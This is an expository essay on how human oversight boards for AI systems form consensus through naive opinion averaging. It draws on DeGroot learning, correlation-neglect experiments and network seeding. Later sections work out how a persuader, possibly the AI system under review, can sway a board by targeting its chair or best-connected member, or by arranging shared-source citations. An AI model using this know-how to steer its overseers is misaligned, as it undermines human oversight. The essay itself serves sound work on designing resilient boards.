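# Steering groups of human overseers who learn naively from one another

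## How a board that averages opinions reaches agreement

Decisions about powerful AI systems often go to a group, such as a company's safety committee, a board of directors, or a panel of outside reviewers who advise a regulator. Its members are overseers, people with a formal say over whether an AI system or company may do something. Few of them examine the system themselves. They work from test results, briefings and summaries, and whoever supplies that material may favor a particular decision. A supplier who does is called a persuader, and can be a person, a company or the AI system under review.

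The case for a group over a single overseer is partly statistical. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, trace it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who observed in the 1780s that a large group can find the truth if each member holds some information that correlates with it and reports that information honestly. Small groups benefit too. If five overseers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. A persuader who wants the wrong answer also has to win over three people instead of one.

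That arithmetic assumes that board members judge independently. In practice they talk before they vote, as they should, since each may know something the others don't. Whether five overseers who learn from each other are still harder to mislead than one depends on how they learn. The simplest account is that they average their opinions.

### The averaging rule

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model, now called DeGroot learning, in his 1974 paper *Reaching a Consensus*. Each member's opinion is a number, such as the probability that an AI system is safe to release. In each round of discussion, every member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and the ones they hear. Each member's weights stay the same from round to round.

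The weights fit in a square table, T, with one row and one column per member. Row i shows how member i divides their attention. The entry T_ij is the share that goes to member j, a zero means that i does not hear j at all, and each row adds up to 1. Attention need not run both ways. If p(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, then

p(t+1) = T p(t)

which is shorthand for everyone averaging at the same moment. Multiplying by T again gives the next round, and so on.

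Averaging opinions is a good way to learn for a single round. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, repeat a justification from the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel. If each starting opinion is the truth plus some independent, bell-shaped noise, a listener's best estimate is a weighted average of what they hear, with more weight on the more precise opinions. From the second round on, the opinions overlap because each contains pieces of the others, but the members keep averaging as though the information in each round were new. This failure to allow for repetition is called persuasion bias.

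Acemoglu and Ozdaglar give an extreme example in which a listener trusts a colleague who never changes their mind. After one round the listener has heard everything the colleague has to offer, yet under DeGroot's rule the listener keeps moving towards the colleague's opinion in every later round. They think most people would eventually notice the repetition, which seems right. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that one member who never changes their mind eventually brings an entire connected group round to their own opinion. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, more bluntly describe this whole family of models as allegories at most.

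The averaging rule exaggerates a real weakness. In laboratory work that Golub and Jackson cite, people in three-person networks updated their beliefs fairly well in some circumstances but did worse with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

### When opinions settle, and on what

Two conditions together guarantee that a DeGroot group reaches agreement. First, each member's opinion must be able to reach every other member, directly or through intermediaries. Otherwise, two factions that never hear each other can disagree forever. Second, the pattern of listening must not trap opinions in a fixed cycle. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, gives a three-person example in which the first member hears only the other two, and those two hear only the first. Starting opinions of 1, 0 and 0 become 0, 1 and 1, then return to 1, 0 and 0, and the cycle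 repeats forever. In a group that meets the first condition, one member who gives some weight to their own opinion is enough to prevent cycling, so it is hardly a worry on a real board.

As long as opinions differ, someone with the lowest opinion hears a higher one and moves up, while someone with the highest hears a lower one and moves down. The gap between the extremes shrinks to zero over time. The board converges on a wrong number just as reliably as on a right one.

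The number it converges on is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a member's share in that average is their influence weight. Finding the weights does not require running the rounds. Call the list of them s, so that the final opinion is s·p(0). Had the clock started one round later, with opinions Tp(0), the group would have ended in the same place, so s·p(0) must equal s·Tp(0) whatever the starting opinions were. That can only hold if

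s = sT

The vector s is the left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. A member's influence is the sum of contributions from everyone who listens to them, where each contribution is the listener's own influence multiplied by the share of attention they give the member. Members therefore have more influence when influential people listen to them. Google ranks web pages with a closely related calculation.

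The weights in s depend only on T, not on anyone's opinions, so before the first briefing arrives, the pattern of listening has already fixed how much each overseer will count.

### A board that talks through its chair

A chair-centred board has five members. The chair hears everyone, while each of the other four hears only themselves and the chair. This arrangement arises easily when members talk to the chair between meetings and seldom to each other. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they hear, so the chair gives one fifth to each of the five opinions, and every other member gives half to their own and half to the chair's.

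Let c be the chair's influence weight and m that of each other member. An ordinary member's opinion gets a weight of 1/5 from the chair, 1/2 from the member themselves and none from anyone else, so m = c/5 + m/2, which gives m = 2c/5. Since c + 4m = 1, the chair's weight is 5/13, about 0.385, and each other member's is 2/13, about 0.154. Golub and Jackson credit DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel with a shortcut. Where attention is mutual and everyone splits it equally, a member's influence is proportional to the number of people they hear, including themselves. The chair hears five people and each of the other four hears two, which totals 13 and gives the same weights. On a fully connected board, where everyone hears everyone, each member's weight is 0.2.

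For example, the chair might put the probability that a system is safe to release at 0.90, while the other four members put it at 0.40. If each member votes for release only if their number is above one half, the vote before discussion is four to one against.

| Round | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.584 | 0.598 |
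| Limit | 0.592 | 0.592 |

After discussion the board votes five to none in favour, although no new evidence has come in. If the lone enthusiast had held an ordinary seat and the chair had been among the doubters, the board would have settled at 0.477 and refused. On the fully connected board it makes no difference who the enthusiast is, because everybody reaches the plain average, 0.50, after one round.

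The board also reaches agreement quickly. In this example the gap between the chair and the others shrinks by 70% each round, so after three rounds it is about 0.014, and an outsider reading the minutes would see five people with practically the same view. Golub and Jackson point out that how fast a group agrees is unrelated to whether it agrees on the truth, so this quick agreement is no evidence that the view is sound.

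### What a Bayesian member would do differently

In round 1 of the table, the chair has heard everyone once and holds an opinion of 0.50, the plain average of all five starting opinions. If those opinions were equally precise and independent, this is the best possible estimate. But the chair keeps listening and moves away from it, to 0.62.

The other four members had shifted from 0.40 to 0.65 only because they had heard the chair's opening opinion, but the chair treated the shift as new information. That opinion's share in the chair's own view was 0.20 after round 1 and 0.44 after round 2, before settling at 0.385.

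A Bayesian chair, one who updates by the rules of probability and allows for where each piece of information came from, would recognise the echo and stay at 0.50. If the other members were Bayesian too, they would understand that the chair's 0.50 already included everyone's opinion, including their own, and would adopt it. The board would agree in two rounds, with every opinion weighted equally, even though four of its members never hear each other.

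The harm from ignoring where opinions came from is easiest to see with yes-or-no evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the textbook case, in which two possibilities start out equally likely and independent readings each point the right way with the same probability. If that probability is 60%, one reading in favour of "safe" raises a listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.60. Each further independent reading that agrees multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so five in agreement bring the odds to 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, and the belief to 0.88.

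Suppose instead that five board members all repeat a single reading. The right belief is still 0.60, but a listener who counts five readings arrives at 0.88 and will feel justified because five colleagues agree. The mistake of treating reports as independent when they share a source is called correlation neglect.

A DeGroot member would avoid this particular error, because the average of five 0.60s is 0.60, and averaging can never move a group beyond its most extreme opinion. Averaging does go wrong once somebody disagrees. Suppose another member has an independent reading that points to "unsafe" and would on its own justify a belief of 0.40. The two real readings cancel, so a Bayesian member returns to 0.50. A member who counts heads sees five against one and believes 0.84. A member who averages arrives at 0.57, which also leans towards "safe", but less confidently. Both count the first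 reading five times, so they give too little weight to the one member who had different information.

Banerjee and Compte (2023), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, doubt that anyone in a large network learns as a Bayesian, because that requires thinking through all the routes by which each report could have travelled. Bayesian learning is more plausible on a board of five, provided that the members pass on their evidence and say where they got it. In a model that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar describe, members can tag each piece of information, so that a listener who receives the same piece twice does not count it as new.

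Rational members can also go wrong if they share only their conclusions. Suppose the five overseers announce their votes one after another, each hearing the earlier votes but not the reasons behind them. In the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, once the first two votes agree, each later member does best to vote the same way whatever their own reading, because two votes outweigh one reading. If each reading is right 60% of the time, and members toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, the first two votes agree on the wrong answer 28% of the time, and the other three overseers then repeat it. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) also notes that Bayesian groups fail to learn under some patterns of who observes whom. The Bayesian board is therefore a benchmark for what the members' information could support, and meeting it requires members to share the information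 itself.

### Do more overseers help?

Naive averaging can still lead a group to the truth. Golub and Jackson consider a group that grows without limit, in which every member starts with an independent opinion that is noisy but right on average. They prove that the whole group converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, so individual errors cancel out when every weight is tiny. If one member keeps a third of the weight, a third of that member's error stays in the result, however many colleagues join.

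DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel had found that, for a group of fixed size, averaging makes the best use of the information only under a knife-edge condition on the weights. Golub and Jackson's result is more hopeful, because it shows that a large group can get arbitrarily close to the truth without using its information perfectly.

Adding members to a chair-centred board does not bring the chair's weight down to zero. With n members, the chair hears n people and each of the others hears two, counting themselves, which gives the chair a weight of n/(3n − 2). That is 0.385 for five members, 0.36 for nine and 0.336 for a hundred and one, and it never falls below one third. On a fully connected board, each member's weight is 1/n, which does go to zero as the board grows, though a committee of a hundred people is unlikely to work that way. Golub and Jackson show that any small group of members has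 the same effect as a chair if everyone else keeps paying it some attention, directly or through others. An executive subcommittee could easily be such a group.

A board of five cannot meet the condition, because at least one of five weights that add up to 1 must be 0.2 or more. The theorem is about a limit, and real boards are far from it. The useful result for them, from Mossel and Tamuz, is that among groups of a given size whose members start with equally reliable yes-or-no readings, the final opinion is most often right when all influence weights are equal.

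Giving the chair more weight makes a five-member board less accurate. Suppose each member starts at 1 or 0 according to a reading that is right 60% of the time, the members average until they agree, and the result is rounded. With equal weights this is a majority vote, which is right 68% of the time. If the chair has weight 5/13 and each other member has 2/13, the chair and any one other member can carry the decision, and the board is right 64% of the time. A lone overseer is right 60% of the time, so routing the conversation through the chair loses more than half of the accuracy the four extra members could add, even though everyone is honest and no one is trying to persuade the others. The chair-centred board's errors are also concentrated in cases where the chair is wrong. In those cases all four others must be right for the board to decide correctly, which happens 13% of the time. On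 the equal-weight board, when a given member is wrong, the board still decides correctly 48% of the time.

All of this assumes that the starting opinions are independent and right on average. A persuader who briefs all five members from the same slanted document breaks that assumption before the averaging begins, and equal weights don't fix the problem.

Members can equalize their influence without changing who talks to whom. For influence to be equal, Wolitzky states, the columns of T must add up to 1 as well as the rows, so that all members receive the same total attention. On the chair-centred board, the ordinary members can achieve this by each giving the chair's opinion a weight of one fifth instead of one half and keeping four fifths for their own. Every influence weight is then 0.2, and the board in the table settles at 0.50, as the fully connected board did. The board reaches agreement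 more slowly, because differences among the four ordinary members now shrink by a fifth per round instead of by half. Discounting the chair that heavily may also be hard when the chair sets the agenda.

Overseers have a further reason to hold on to their own first judgment. People mishear each other, or hear what suits them, and under pure averaging these errors accumulate. If every member's average comes out 0.01 too favourable in each round, the board's opinion rises by 0.01 a round for as long as members keep talking. Banerjee and Compte call these echo effects, because one member's error raises the others' opinions, which then raise that member's own. They study a rule, due to Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which each member permanently keeps some weight on the opinion they started with. If that weight is one fifth, the rise from the same misperception levels off at 0.04.

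Banerjee and Compte find that without errors, members who want to be accurate do best with DeGroot's rule, but that any lasting error, however small, makes some anchoring worthwhile. Of the simple networks they compare, the worst is the star, in which everyone communicates through one central person, as on a chair-centred board. It does worst because the central person passes errors on to everybody at once. Banerjee and Compte also find that members who choose their anchoring for their own accuracy usually anchor too little, because they overlook that an opinion which stays partly their own is also more useful to the colleagues who hear it. An anchored board never quite agrees, which some chairs would mistake for a failure of the meeting.

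## Experiments on whether people average opinions and count information twice

A member who averages opinions and a Bayesian member behave differently only after the first round of discussion, when the opinions they hear begin to share some of the same information. To find out which kind of member real people resemble, experimenters have either put people in small networks and recorded exactly what each person heard, or given individuals a set of reports that overlap in a known way.

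### Majority followers in Indian villages and at a Mexican university

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran the same game with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. Seven people played at a time. The experimenters picked one of two bags at random, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow. Each player privately saw one ball from the chosen bag, so a player who guessed from that ball alone would be right five times in seven. The players then sat apart, each with a drawing of the whole network, and guessed which bag it was. Before each new guess, they saw only their network neighbours' past guesses. Games lasted six rounds on average. In India, a correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned 100 rupees, most of a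 day's wage.

Players could share only their guesses, not probabilities or reasons. In this setting, a member who averages opinions follows the majority of the guesses they last saw, counting their own, and keeps their own guess in a tie. This rule can keep a group stuck on a wrong guess. Chandrasekhar and colleagues define a clan as a group whose members each have at least as many neighbours inside the group as outside it. If everyone in a clan follows the majority and they all make the same guess in some round, each of them sees a majority for that guess in every later round, whatever the rest of the network thinks. They then never change their guess, even if it is wrong. Bayesian players often would, because they consider what a neighbour's change of mind reveals about people further away.

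Other tests involve players who have nothing left to learn. A neighbour's first guess reveals the colour of their ball. If a player hears everyone that the neighbour hears, the neighbour's later guesses add no information, so a Bayesian ignores them. The chair of a chair-centred board is in this position. The chair who started at 0.90 drifted from 0.50 to 0.62 by reacting to the other members' later opinions. Sometimes a player can also work out which colour most of the seven players drew, and a Bayesian never changes their guess after that.

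| How often players departed from Bayesian behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stayed on a wrong guess that Bayesian players would have left | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A player who could work out what most players drew followed the majority away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A player reacted to later guesses from a neighbour who had nothing new to report | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A player failed to copy a neighbour who heard everyone they heard and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |

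The last row is the weakest evidence of naivety. Copying a better-placed neighbour makes sense only if that neighbour reasons well, so a Bayesian villager who doubted this had good reason not to copy.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also fitted a model in which every player is either a Bayesian or a majority follower. The best fit had 10% Bayesians among the villagers and 50% among the students. Given standard errors of 0.13 and 0.18, the share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a third in the villages, and from about 14% to 86% at the university. Players also made mistakes. In the second round, both types should go with the majority, but about 13% of guesses went against it. The two groups differed in country, income and the year they played as well as in education, so education may not explain why the students did better.

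One Bayesian can help a small board, but it matters where they sit. Suppose that on the chair-centred board the chair starts at 0.90 and the others at 0.40, where the best estimate is 0.50. If only the chair is Bayesian, the chair stops at 0.50 after one round, and the other members reach 0.54 by the third round and keep approaching 0.50. If the only Bayesian has an ordinary seat, that member can also work out the right answer from the chair's first revision, but the chair keeps averaging and the remaining members are still near 0.60 after three rounds. If half of all overseers were Bayesian, a board of five would have at least one 97% of the time, but a Bayesian chair only half the time.

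The result about clans depends on people exchanging bare guesses. In a large network where nobody has too many neighbours, members who exchange exact numbers and average them find the truth, because small shifts of opinion still spread. On a small board, exchanging only votes can be safer. When the chair at 0.90 and the four members at 0.40 exchanged probabilities, they all voted for release. If they exchange only votes, the chair counts four votes against release and only their own in favour, and switches. Each of the others counts one vote each way, their own and the chair's, and keeps their own, so the board refuses. The drawback is that a split can last forever. If two other members had sided with the chair, the three of them would have formed a clan, and the board would have stayed at three to two.

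### Whether listening adds to influence

Under the averaging rule, members gain influence when others listen to them. Listening to more people doesn't by itself raise a member's influence, and can lower it, because the member then gives their own opinion less weight. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues tested this in *Influential Listeners* with networks of four people. Each person started with a private number, and everyone tried to estimate the average of all four numbers by passing estimates along the network's connections.

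The final estimates showed double counting, as the averaging rule predicts. But in their 2010 working paper, Corazzini and colleagues reported that the most influential people were those who heard the most others, whereas the rule predicts that they would be those whom the most others heard. The version published in 2012 makes the milder claim that both hearing others and being heard contribute to influence. Their explanation is that people pay more attention to someone who has listened to more people.

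That habit seems reasonable, since a colleague who has consulted widely usually knows more. But it doesn't stop anyone from counting the same opinion twice, and on a chair-centred board it makes matters worse. Suppose each member weights every opinion by the number of people its holder hears, which is five for the chair and two for each of the others. The chair's influence weight then rises from 0.385 to 0.537, more than the other four members' combined. If everyone starts from a yes-or-no reading, the board is therefore exactly as accurate as its chair would be alone.

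It is unclear how far to rely on this result, because another experiment, also with four people and with three different networks, found that people with more listeners had too much influence. The averaging rule predicts this, and the results did not fit the idea that influence goes to those who listen more. Both experiments found that people count repeated information too heavily, but they differ on who gains influence from it. This difference hardly matters on a chair-centred board, because the chair hears everybody and is heard by everybody.

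### Counting one source several times

The opinions a network reaches depend on several people's reasoning at once, so they are a poor guide to how any one person handles repeated information. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used no network and instead gave each participant four reports from computers.

Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was noisy but right on average. In the control version, participants learned all four estimates. In the other version, they saw A's estimate directly, while three intermediaries each reported the average of A's estimate and one of the other three computers' estimates. Participants knew about this arrangement.

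In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Participants with overlapping reports saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. To undo the overlap, they had to double each intermediary's number and subtract computer A's 12, which gives 9, 10 and 0. Simply averaging the four reports gives 9.88, because computer A's number then has a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter. The median answer was 9.2 among these participants and 8 in the control version.

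Enke and Zimmermann measure the error on a scale where 0 means full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. Over ten such tasks, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control version. Tripling the stakes hardly changed the median for overlapping reports (0.65), and participants did no better in later tasks than in earlier ones.

People varied a great deal. When the researchers sorted the participants statistically into two types, about 17% corrected almost perfectly and the other 83% had an average error of 0.79. In an earlier version of the work, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) report that people with higher cognitive ability made smaller errors. The researchers also found the same neglect in a more natural task, in which participants read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth.

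Most participants could do the arithmetic once they thought of it. In one version, they received a short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do and what that implies for the intermediaries' estimates. The hint didn't explain how to correct for the overlap, yet the median error fell to 0.09. The average error fell less, from 0.62 to about 0.25, so some people went on double-counting. Explicit advice to work out the average of the computers' own estimates brought the median error to zero, as did a simpler task with fewer reports. When participants alternated between overlapping and independent reports, which makes the contrast hard to miss, the median error was 0.02.

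The participants did adjust for some distortions in what they read. When the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, participants corrected for it almost perfectly. In another version, machines added a stated amount to each of the overlapping averages, and participants subtracted that amount but then double-counted what was left. An overseer who behaved the same way would discount a company's own safety report for its known slant but still count it again in each outside report that drew on it.

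Trading in a market did little to help people correct each other's errors. Enke and Zimmermann had groups of eight trade assets whose value was the number they were trying to estimate, and told them the true value after every round. Traders with overlapping reports still had a median error of 0.69, and prices were too high or too low in the direction the error predicts. All the traders had the same reports, so nobody had better information to pass on. A few had presumably reasoned better, but they could show this only through their offers to buy and sell, and could not explain their reasoning.

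### Agreement that rests on one expert

Overseers mostly read prose, where an overlap is likely to appear as several documents that cite the same expert. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. Some read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one that predicted the opposite. Others read the same mix, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side.

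On a 100-point scale, readers with four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident of growth than readers with one article on each side. Readers whose four articles shared an expert were 13 points more confident, and the 2-point difference could be due to chance. They had noticed the names, since they could pick the experts they had read about from a list much more often than chance would predict.

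Readers might have assumed that four journalists would not all quote a poor expert. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, and gave every reader the same six facts in its favour. The boost was 12 points with separate sources and 11 with a shared one. Asking people to name the sources before giving their rating also made little difference. The boosts were then 14 and 11 points, although a partial discount for the shared source appeared when the researchers excluded the most extreme answers.

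In a further experiment, they first asked participants whether agreement was more believable when it came from separate sources or a shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose a shared source. Among those who correctly chose separate sources, agreement from separate sources raised confidence by 20 points, and agreement from a shared source still raised it by 14. With only 79 people in that comparison, a real gap of 6 points could easily be mistaken for chance, so some of them may have discounted the shared source a little, though by their own standard they should have discounted it far more.

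People did much better with claims that someone could witness. When the articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus, four separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles quoting one witness raised it by only 4. Overseers judge some claims of this kind. If four memos report that an AI system deleted a file during a test, and all four rely on the same engineer who saw it, most readers will probably recognise that there is only one witness. Whether the system is safe to release is more like the future of the Japanese economy. Both questions take expert inference from incomplete data, and in such cases the shared source is much easier to forget.

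It can be reasonable to trust a source that many people cite, since they may have chosen it because it is good. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), note that participants in earlier experiments reasoned this way, describing an expert as especially credible because so many posts cited the same name. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, point to evidence that people also take agreement as a sign of competence. Both inferences fail if a persuader picked the expert and arranged the citations. This manufactured consensus may raise the board's opinion of the source as well as of the claim.

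Later experiments suggest that the illusion is less complete. Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that four articles were too few for people to notice the repetition. In two experiments, with 132 and 146 people, they showed social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one on each side and then adding nine more, all on one side, in batches of three. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. It then kept rising for readers who saw different experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. It did not fall back, so the first few repetitions had a lasting effect. The researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen, so the result describes fairly attentive readers.

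People differ in how well they tell independent agreement from repeated information. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had 78 Americans judge 60 real-world claims each, and almost all of them moved towards whatever consensus they saw. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, the group as a whole trusted independent agreement slightly more, but only 23% of participants did so consistently. That share is close to the 17% who corrected almost perfectly in Enke and Zimmermann's task, though the two tasks measure different things. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment in which people favoured independent sources only when the experimenters strongly emphasised the independence.

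### What changes when overseers can question each other

The participants in these experiments were villagers, students and members of the public, guessing about bags, containers and policies in which they had no particular stake. Overseers differ from them in some ways that would make averaging opinions and counting information twice more likely, and in other ways that would make it less likely.

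If the link with cognitive ability holds outside the laboratory, overseers selected for technical judgment should double-count less than average. More importantly, they can ask a colleague where an opinion came from, which the players in India and Mexico could not do. Asking should reduce double-counting in much the same way as the hint that cut the median error from 0.68 to 0.09.

Conversation also lets people pass on reasons. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires each estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed four of the questions for a minute each and recorded an answer they could agree on. Averaging the answers of a few groups gave better estimates than averaging everyone's individual estimates. The groups were the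 size of a small board, but nobody was trying to mislead them, and each group reached its answer without hearing the others.

The error is likely to be larger with the material that overseers use. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had a diagram showing which report contained which estimate, and the players in Karnataka and Mexico City had a drawing of their network. A board rarely has anything similar. It may also have dozens of reports, and people in the laboratory did worse as the number of reports grew. Higher stakes may not help much, since tripling the payment did so little. The experimenters also disclosed the overlap between reports, which a persuader has an incentive to leave out of the briefing.

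Overseers who question each other should probably do better than most of these participants if the board knows where its reports come from. If it doesn't, they may well do worse, however able they are, because nobody can subtract computer A's 12 from a report without knowing that the report includes it. Even the successful hint relied on such knowledge, since it only asked people to look again at a diagram they already had.

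## Persuading the best-connected member first

When members count the same information twice, they give extra weight to the colleague whose opinion keeps coming back to them through others. A persuader who knows who talks to whom on a board can approach that colleague first and rely on the board's discussions to persuade the others. Economists use the term "seeding" for choosing which members to inform or persuade first so that their opinion spreads.

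### Position as well as accuracy

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, showed that when members don't account for hearing the same information repeatedly, a colleague's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. In their model, members weight each opinion by its precision, which is correct in the first round, but never adjust the weights afterwards.

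Precision here means 1 divided by the variance of the noise, so a reading with twice the precision is worth two ordinary readings. Suppose one of the four ordinary members of a chair-centred board is a specialist with such a reading, and everybody knows it. The board's five readings are then worth six ordinary ones, so the best estimate gives the specialist a weight of one third and everyone else, including the chair, one sixth. If the members keep averaging with their first-round weights, the specialist and the chair each end up with one third, even though the chair's reading is an ordinary one. The other three members end up with one ninth each.

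A member's influence depends on who listens to them as well as how many people do. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the averaging rule on groups of four. In one network, two members had two listeners each, but their predicted influence weights were 19% and 36%. Only the more influential of the two was heard by a third member, whom everyone else heard. That third member had a predicted weight of 38%, and the last member, with one listener, had 7%. Once participants had some practice at the task, the weights estimated from their answers came close to these predictions. On a real board, the second most influential person could be a quiet member whom the chair consults before every meeting.

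### Many disagreements become one

DeMarzo and colleagues also proved that if a group's members listen to the same people on every issue, their remaining disagreements eventually line up along a single spectrum, like left and right in politics.

A hypothetical board has two engineers, two lawyers and a chair. Each engineer hears the other engineer and the chair, each lawyer hears the other lawyer and the chair, and the chair hears everyone. Members give equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear. The board discusses two unrelated questions. On each question, four members start with an opinion of 0.50 and one starts with a different opinion.

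| Question | Who starts apart | Engineers after two rounds | Chair | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the test results reliable? | One engineer, at 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Is the incident plan adequate? | One lawyer, at 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The engineers are now optimistic on both questions, the lawyers are pessimistic, and the chair is in between. At the start, one engineer liked the test results and one lawyer disliked the incident plan, but nobody had a general outlook.

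Different kinds of disagreement die out at different speeds. The two engineers hear exactly the same three people, so any difference between them disappears after one round, and likewise for the lawyers. A gap between the chair and the rest shrinks by 87% per round. A gap between the engineers and the lawyers shrinks by only a third, so after a few rounds it is nearly all that remains. In general, member i's opinion on issue k after t rounds is approximately

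c_k + λᵗ a_k v_i

where c_k is the opinion on which the group will settle, λ is the shrinking factor of the slowest-fading disagreement, a_k measures how far issue k divided the group along that line, and v_i is the member's place on the spectrum. Only v_i depends on the member, and it is the same for every issue. The order can flip from one issue to another, because a_k can be negative, but the camps stay the same.

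The chair-centred board is an exception. Its four ordinary members are interchangeable, and any disagreement among them halves each round, so no single division outlasts the others. If two of them talk to each other even a little more, one division will outlast the rest.

Someone reading the minutes of the board in the table might conclude that the board contains two schools of thought about AI risk. They might also count the lawyers' shared doubts about the incident plan as two opinions, even though the doubts came from only one person. A persuader could use a member's position on one question to predict their likely position on the next.

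It is unclear how often this happens outside the model. Page (2020), in *Assessing the unidimensionality of political opinions*, tested it indirectly with a large survey taken before a French presidential election and found that opinions were far from unidimensional. A country fits the model poorly, since voters keep receiving news and rarely talk until they nearly agree. A small board that meets often fits better. But the result requires members to listen to the same people to the same degree on every issue, and they probably listen more to the lawyers on legal questions and to the engineers on technical ones.

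### How far one member moves the board

The seeding rule follows directly from the influence weights. If member i has weight s_i and a persuader moves that member's starting opinion by d, the final opinion moves by

s_i × d

On a chair-centred board, moving the chair's opinion by 0.5 moves the final opinion by 0.5 × 5/13, or about 0.19. Moving an ordinary member's opinion by the same amount moves it by about 0.08. On a fully connected board, the same change in any member's opinion moves it by 0.10. If everyone is equally easy to persuade, a persuader who can move only one member of a chair-centred board does best with the chair.

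The difference can decide the outcome. Suppose all five members start at 0.40 and the board approves a release if it settles above 0.50. On the chair-centred board, a persuader can win approval by raising the chair's opinion just above 0.66. On the fully connected board, a persuader who targets one member has to raise that member's opinion above 0.90. Persuading a single ordinary member of the chair-centred board cannot win approval, because that member's opinion would have to exceed 1. Routing discussion through a chair therefore protects the board against a captured ordinary member but makes it much more vulnerable to a captured chair.

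The advice to concentrate on the chair depends on how much effort persuasion takes. *Optimal Influence Design in Networks* (Jeong and Shin, 2021) assumes that the effort needed to move someone's opinion rises with the square of the distance moved. The easiest way to shift a board's final opinion is then to move every member a little, in proportion to their influence weight. To raise the chair-centred board from 0.40 to 0.50, a persuader would move the chair by about 0.16 and each of the others by 0.06. Working on the chair alone would take 64% more effort. The fully connected board takes only about a fifth more effort to move than the chair-centred one, so equal influence weights offer much less extra protection against a persuader who can talk to everyone.

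An influence weight describes where opinions end up after many rounds of discussion, but boards often vote sooner. On the chair-centred board, the chair's starting opinion makes up 44% of the average opinion after one round and 38% in the long run. Briefing the chair beforehand therefore has slightly more effect on a board that votes straight after one discussion.

Keeping secret who talks to whom would not help much. Jeong and Shin show that in a large network, a persuader who knows only how groups of people tend to listen to each other can do almost as well as one who knows every connection. On a board of five, an outsider can probably guess who talks to whom from the list of committee posts.

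### Groups of forty with and without a centre

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared groups that had a central member with groups that had none. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. They answered once alone and then revised twice, each time after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in a network. In 13 groups of 40, everyone had four neighbours. In another 13, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer. The screens looked the same in both conditions.

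Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the initial answers. In the decentralised groups, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In control groups, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. DeGroot learning with equal weights would have left the decentralised groups' average unchanged. The average improved because people with worse answers tended to revise them more, which gave better-informed people more influence. Fixed weights leave out this effect, which is a point in favour of letting overseers talk.

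In the centralised groups, the result depended on the central person's first answer. In the 30 cases where it lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. In the 27 cases where it lay on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. This nearly even split is what one would expect when the central person is chosen at random, but a persuader who can reach that person can make every case harmful.

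The groups also could not have protected themselves by choosing a central person with a good record, because people who were accurate on one type of question were hardly more accurate on the others (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). Expertise in AI safety presumably carries over between questions better than skill at estimating numbers of sweets, so a board has a better chance of picking a good chair.

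Later work narrows the case against central members. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They found that centralised influence reduced errors when the initial estimates included a few enormous ones, and increased errors when the estimates were spread more evenly. One absurd guess can ruin a plain average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made it.

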